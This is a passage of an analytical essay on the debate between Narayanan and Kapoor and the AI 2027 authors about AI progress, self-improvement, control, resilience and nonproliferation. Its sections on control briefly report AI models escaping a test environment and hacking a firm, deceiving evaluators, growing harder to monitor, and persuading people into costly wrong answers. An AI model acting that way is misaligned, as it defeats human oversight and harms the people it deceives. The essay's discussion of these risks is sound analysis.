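The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is harder to test, because researchers cannot ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which some participants were asked only whether they believed a claim and others were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without being tricked.

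Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. In their study, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The quiz takers earned money for accuracy, and the model was better than the human persuaders at talking them into wrong answers that reduced their earnings. This counts against the prediction but does not test it exactly, because the human persuaders had a financial incentive to succeed but were not trained experts, and losing a little quiz money is much less serious than handing over one's savings. The prediction is still open, but the evidence leans against it.

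### Limits outside the system

The essay gives one paragraph to recursive self-improvement, which Alexander considers the key disagreement. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might speed up the invention of new methods without limit, but they think it more likely that automation will gradually take on a larger role in AI research, as it has for years. They also doubt that more research brings proportionally more progress. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

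Alexander replied that his side doesn't expect a sudden jump either. He argued that exponential growth is continuous but can still be steep enough to be dangerous. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether progress will be smooth than about what faster research would lead to.

In the keynote, Narayanan separated four things that people often treat as one: AI that builds its successor, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them implies any of the others. For example, even a very clever inventor of a new medicine would need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Self-improvement is also a loose term. It could mean a program that tries small changes to a model and keeps those that work, or a system that replaces the creativity of all the world's AI researchers.

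An earlier follow-up essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, takes its title from the same idea. Narayanan thinks that today's models could already transform the economy over a couple of decades, once institutions and products catch up, and that no laboratory achievement will suddenly bring about that change.

Limits outside the system are a good reason to doubt that cures will appear overnight, but a poor reason to doubt rapid progress in mathematics, programming or AI. Mathematical proofs and most software do not need clinical trials. Neither does most AI research, although experiments on large models still take time and computing power.

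Narayanan's position on self-improvement has changed mainly in how prominently he presents it as a possible exception to his thesis. In the guide, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even in the face of self-improving AI, and that the field was "nowhere close" to it, but they conceded the exception in a footnote. In the keynote ten months later, he included the exception in the thesis itself, calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as through recursive self-improvement. He also said that self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory, though in Seoul he still maintained that it would not suddenly put everyone out of work.

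Narayanan now seems to think self-improvement is closer than he once did. In a note from September 2026, he mentioned that his team's tests of AI agents on open-ended research had found weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but he set these aside because AI might overcome them soon. His remaining argument was that people would still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can formalise. He added that human control could break down at "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop without people.

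### The forecasts the two camps shared

The joint statement describes strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that could learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor added that whether a system qualifies depends on its environment as well as its design.

Both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best people on every capability benchmark that the makers of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 had reported. AI is on track to do so. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. However, both camps called the outcome only possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor never thought that high scores would make the corresponding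 jobs easy to automate.

All of them were too cautious about science. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. On October 16, 2026, an internal Claude model found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, that runs faster than most theorists had thought possible. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had no human input. The forecast could be saved only on the technicality that mathematics is not science. The result fits Narayanan's observation in July that AI does best at tasks whose answers can be checked. It is harder to reconcile with his view that language models were nowhere close to the great flashes of human insight.

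The AI 2027 team agreed to the forecast "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI had moved later since April 2025, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This implies medians close to the start of 2028, although the definition differs slightly from that of strong AGI. The group's expected dates moved several years later and then back again in about 19 months, so no single set deserves much weight.

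### Faster research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The update relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The evaluation group METR (2026) published such an estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR put this share at about 80% but attached "substantial uncertainty" to the figure. He also notes that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

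Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's own index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which can be true without a measurable speed-up. METR's estimate is the better evidence about Anthropic, since it comes from outside the company, but it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

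This evidence counts against the claim that the field was "nowhere close" to self-improvement. Fourteen months after the guide, an outside evaluator thinks AI has substantially sped up research at a leading laboratory. However, a closed loop would still require more than a doubled pace. Each gain would have to make the next one come sooner, without people holding up the process. The estimate also covers the well-specified tasks on which Narayanan expects AI to do best. Moreover, the essay predicted gradually increasing automation.

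METR's estimate has much less bearing on the claim about society, because it measures what happens inside a laboratory. While Anthropic's research accelerated, the share of American working hours involving AI rose only slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Alexander could answer that his argument is about what happens once AI research no longer requires people. By DeepMind's figures, most code changes still require them.

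## Resilience or limits on who can have powerful AI

If people can stay ahead of AI, they can guard against its misuse much as they guard against other crime. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences should be outside the model. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that better training will not fix this, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have.

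Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker might have AI search social media for personal details, choose targets, write each of them a convincing message and then use the stolen passwords. They say that no single step is malicious on its own. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker's own program connects the steps. Access to the user's files and search history would help the model detect misuse, but anyone who tricked the model might then steal that data. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browser warnings, operating systems and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters. Against biological weapons, they would likewise focus on the purchase of materials and the screening of orders.

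This argument is convincing about the email but less so about the stolen passwords, which ought to make a model suspicious. It also overlooks that the company running the model can see far more than a single request. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, describes a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Claude's training did not stop them, which supports the essay. But Anthropic was well placed to notice the campaign because the hackers were using a model it runs. It could not have monitored them if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

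### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that goes wrong without anyone misusing it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They have in mind the kinds of auditing and monitoring that engineers already use for other risky systems. They do not want a person to approve every action, because tired reviewers would soon approve everything, or less careful competitors would win.

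Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary business caution to help. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, a company would stop using it long before trusting it with more important work. Some AI systems might behave well in tests and badly once they have power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission, since armed forces are among the users Alexander considers most important, and a country at war has strong reasons to loosen human oversight.

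In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander agrees that control is useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, and says that even his own team's scenario relies on it to buy time. He expects control to fail later, and explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal, but nothing will stop Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, if it is determined to get you. Spy agencies that face such opponents also check whether their own staff are loyal, and Alexander thinks alignment serves the same purpose for AI.

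The analogy only works if AI becomes as formidable as Alexander expects, which the two sides already dispute. Spy agencies also restrict what loyal employees can see, because their checks on employees sometimes fail. But Alexander is right that ordinary security assumes a limited opponent, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no plan for an unlimited one beyond never letting a system acquire that much power.

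Recent evidence suggests that control is harder than the guide implied. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), OpenAI indicated in July that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked an AI firm on their own initiative. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

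Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious. Two months after the guide, they agreed in the joint statement in Asterisk that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss. They see this as a reason to rely on control, but it is also a problem for their argument about business caution, which assumes that bad behaviour will show up in minor jobs first.

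### Risks that might be zero

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the risk might really be zero and research could find out whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, which further observation improved. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because an estimate of 10% over the next decade, for example, would mostly reflect events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would not help much.

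Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The usual method is to multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. Car insurers can do this because they have records of many accidents, and poker players can because they know what is in the deck. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. They add that a government in a liberal democracy should not justify restrictions by taking one side of a question on which sensible citizens disagree.

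Alexander replied that the distinction fails even for nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would give each catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%. Facts we do not yet have could also be decisive in both cases. For nuclear war, one such fact is whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon.

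He is right that the line is blurred, though he concedes that AI is the harder case. Disagreement among forecasters doesn't refute the distinction, however, because Narayanan and Kapoor are asking whether research could settle the question. But the possibility that a risk is zero doesn't justify giving it a low priority. It is a good reason to study the risk, as astronomers did when they watched YR4 more closely. They also knew when YR4 would arrive, whereas people might only learn whether a very powerful AI is dangerous by building it.

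Alexander's other example is COVID. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the new virus's rapid spread, from "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes that quickly. Alexander says people who waited for proof waited too long, and he accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as if it were safety.

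The example shows that waiting can do great harm, but by that date the virus had already killed thousands of people, and an AI takeover has no such count to extrapolate from. Alexander also admits that he is inferring the advice to ignore speculative risks, which the essay never gives explicitly. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare, with measures that would help whichever side is right. Similarly, better hospitals and disease monitoring would have been worth having in 2020 even if the people who relied on base rates had been correct.

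Unfortunately, Narayanan and Kapoor have not directly answered these objections, which are the main ones to their argument about safety. In the guide, they answered Alexander only on self-improvement, the spread of AI and forecasting, and did not discuss nuclear war, COVID or Mossad.

### Four groups of policies

Resilience, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, includes both making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm when they do. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

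| Purpose | Examples | Effect if superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Build knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helpful |
| Prepare for particular dangers | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, AI for defenders | Still helpful |
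| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope everyone can support the first three groups. They recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That is sensible advice about regulators and competition, but it doesn't work for open models, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

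### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation includes export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their methods, the cost of training a model to any given level of ability keeps falling, and criminals can ignore licences. Governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to keep up.

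Narayanan and Kapoor also think that limiting who can have powerful AI would create new dangers. If only a few companies may build it, they gain market power, and outside researchers lose the access they need to study its safety. Many products would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. One leaked model could defeat the policy, and a society that had relied on it would have neglected its other defences.

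Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but they see no equivalent for AI. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so nonproliferation can delay access by only a few months. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

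Events in 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that limits on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce. The United States wanted to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from criminals and rival states. But according to Small Wars Journal, companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with abilities like those of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

### The case for restrictions

Of the essay's respondents, Thompson comes closest to defending such limits. In a passage Kapoor and Narayanan quote, he says that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep overly dangerous products off the market.

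As he points out, AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee, which is a serious problem for resilience. An email filter protects against phishing, and screening orders for genetic material protects against some biological attacks. But nobody can build a defence of this kind against an ability nobody has predicted. Holding a model back until people have studied it gives some protection even against dangers nobody has foreseen.

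A delay of a few months may also help more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute reply that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. If AI can find and repair software flaws quickly, defenders could fix many of the worst ones in a few months. AI also has more of a physical bottleneck than they acknowledge, since training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

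Resilience needs money and effort from thousands of schools, hospitals, power companies and public agencies, while a restriction needs the cooperation of only a handful of AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at organising the work resilience requires and that its record so far is "underwhelming". Someone who doubts that governments will improve could reasonably prefer a restriction that some people get around to a better policy that is never carried out.

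Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might be necessary if AI did become a superintelligence. Giving everyone a copy of such a system would be unlikely to protect them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is to ask where the restrictions would stop, and whether supporters would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or limit where researchers may travel. Thompson is vague about this, and the pressure for stricter rules would grow as capable models became cheaper. The evidence favours temporary limits on the newest models over permanent limits on who can have a given ability, but temporary limits only help if defenders use the time to prepare.

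### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found worrying bugs in it in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could work out how to exploit them. In August 2026, during an OpenAI-funded audit, the security firm Calif found the first of two critical flaws with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, a team at Google's security company Wiz found them independently a few weeks later, also with AI.

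A small group then worked in secret for about ten weeks. The repair changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). The news leaked one day before the planned release. The flaws' official reference numbers appeared on forums, Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack, and another company released software that already contained the fix. European and British cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. PHP published its emergency patches on October 21.

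*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, before the public leak, and reports mass activity soon after the patches. On October 25, a suspected China-linked attacker took control of 25 servers, apparently with AI's help. Three of the servers were in a US government-affiliated environment. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the targets were firewalls running PHP 8.0. The emergency patches covered only version 8.2 and later.

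Even so, Whittaker judged at the end of October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. But Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that researchers had meanwhile found a related flaw that reopened the same line of attack despite the patches.

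OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had used only generally available models, was more cautious and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because banning such models would have taken the tool away from the people who found the flaws. But attackers with the same knowledge could have used the same models.

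AI gave defenders the advantage while they were looking for the flaws, and they had a head start of about ten weeks. The advantage shifted to attackers once the flaws were public, because an attacker needs only one working method, while the repair has to reach millions of servers, including old ones that nobody maintains. AI therefore seems to help defenders who can update quickly and hurt those who can't. Kapoor and Narayanan had worried about defenders who can't, naming schools, hospitals and small government agencies.

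The case also makes the choice between resilience and restriction look less stark. The defenders' plan depended on limiting who knew about the flaws. The secret eventually got out, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect with any such limit, but by then the defenders had had time to write the fix.

### What both camps want

Despite these disputes, the two camps agreed on several policies in their joint statement in Asterisk. They want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate AI systems regularly, during and at the end of training. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside safety researchers. They also want governments to hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.

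Both camps oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. The AI 2027 camp might hand over some responsibilities in the future, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Both camps also agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that the public should learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

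The US government has since taken up part of this list. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline puts into practice a set of voluntary commitments from September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?*

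Outside audits are the clearest overlap with the joint statement, but the two camps wanted compulsory transparency. The companies must choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on January 31, 2027. Neither deadline concerns whistleblowers or AI control of critical systems.

Hiring an auditor also does not ensure that the public sees the evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report on its research. A company could keep its auditor's findings private and still meet the December deadline, but that would fall short of what the two camps asked for.
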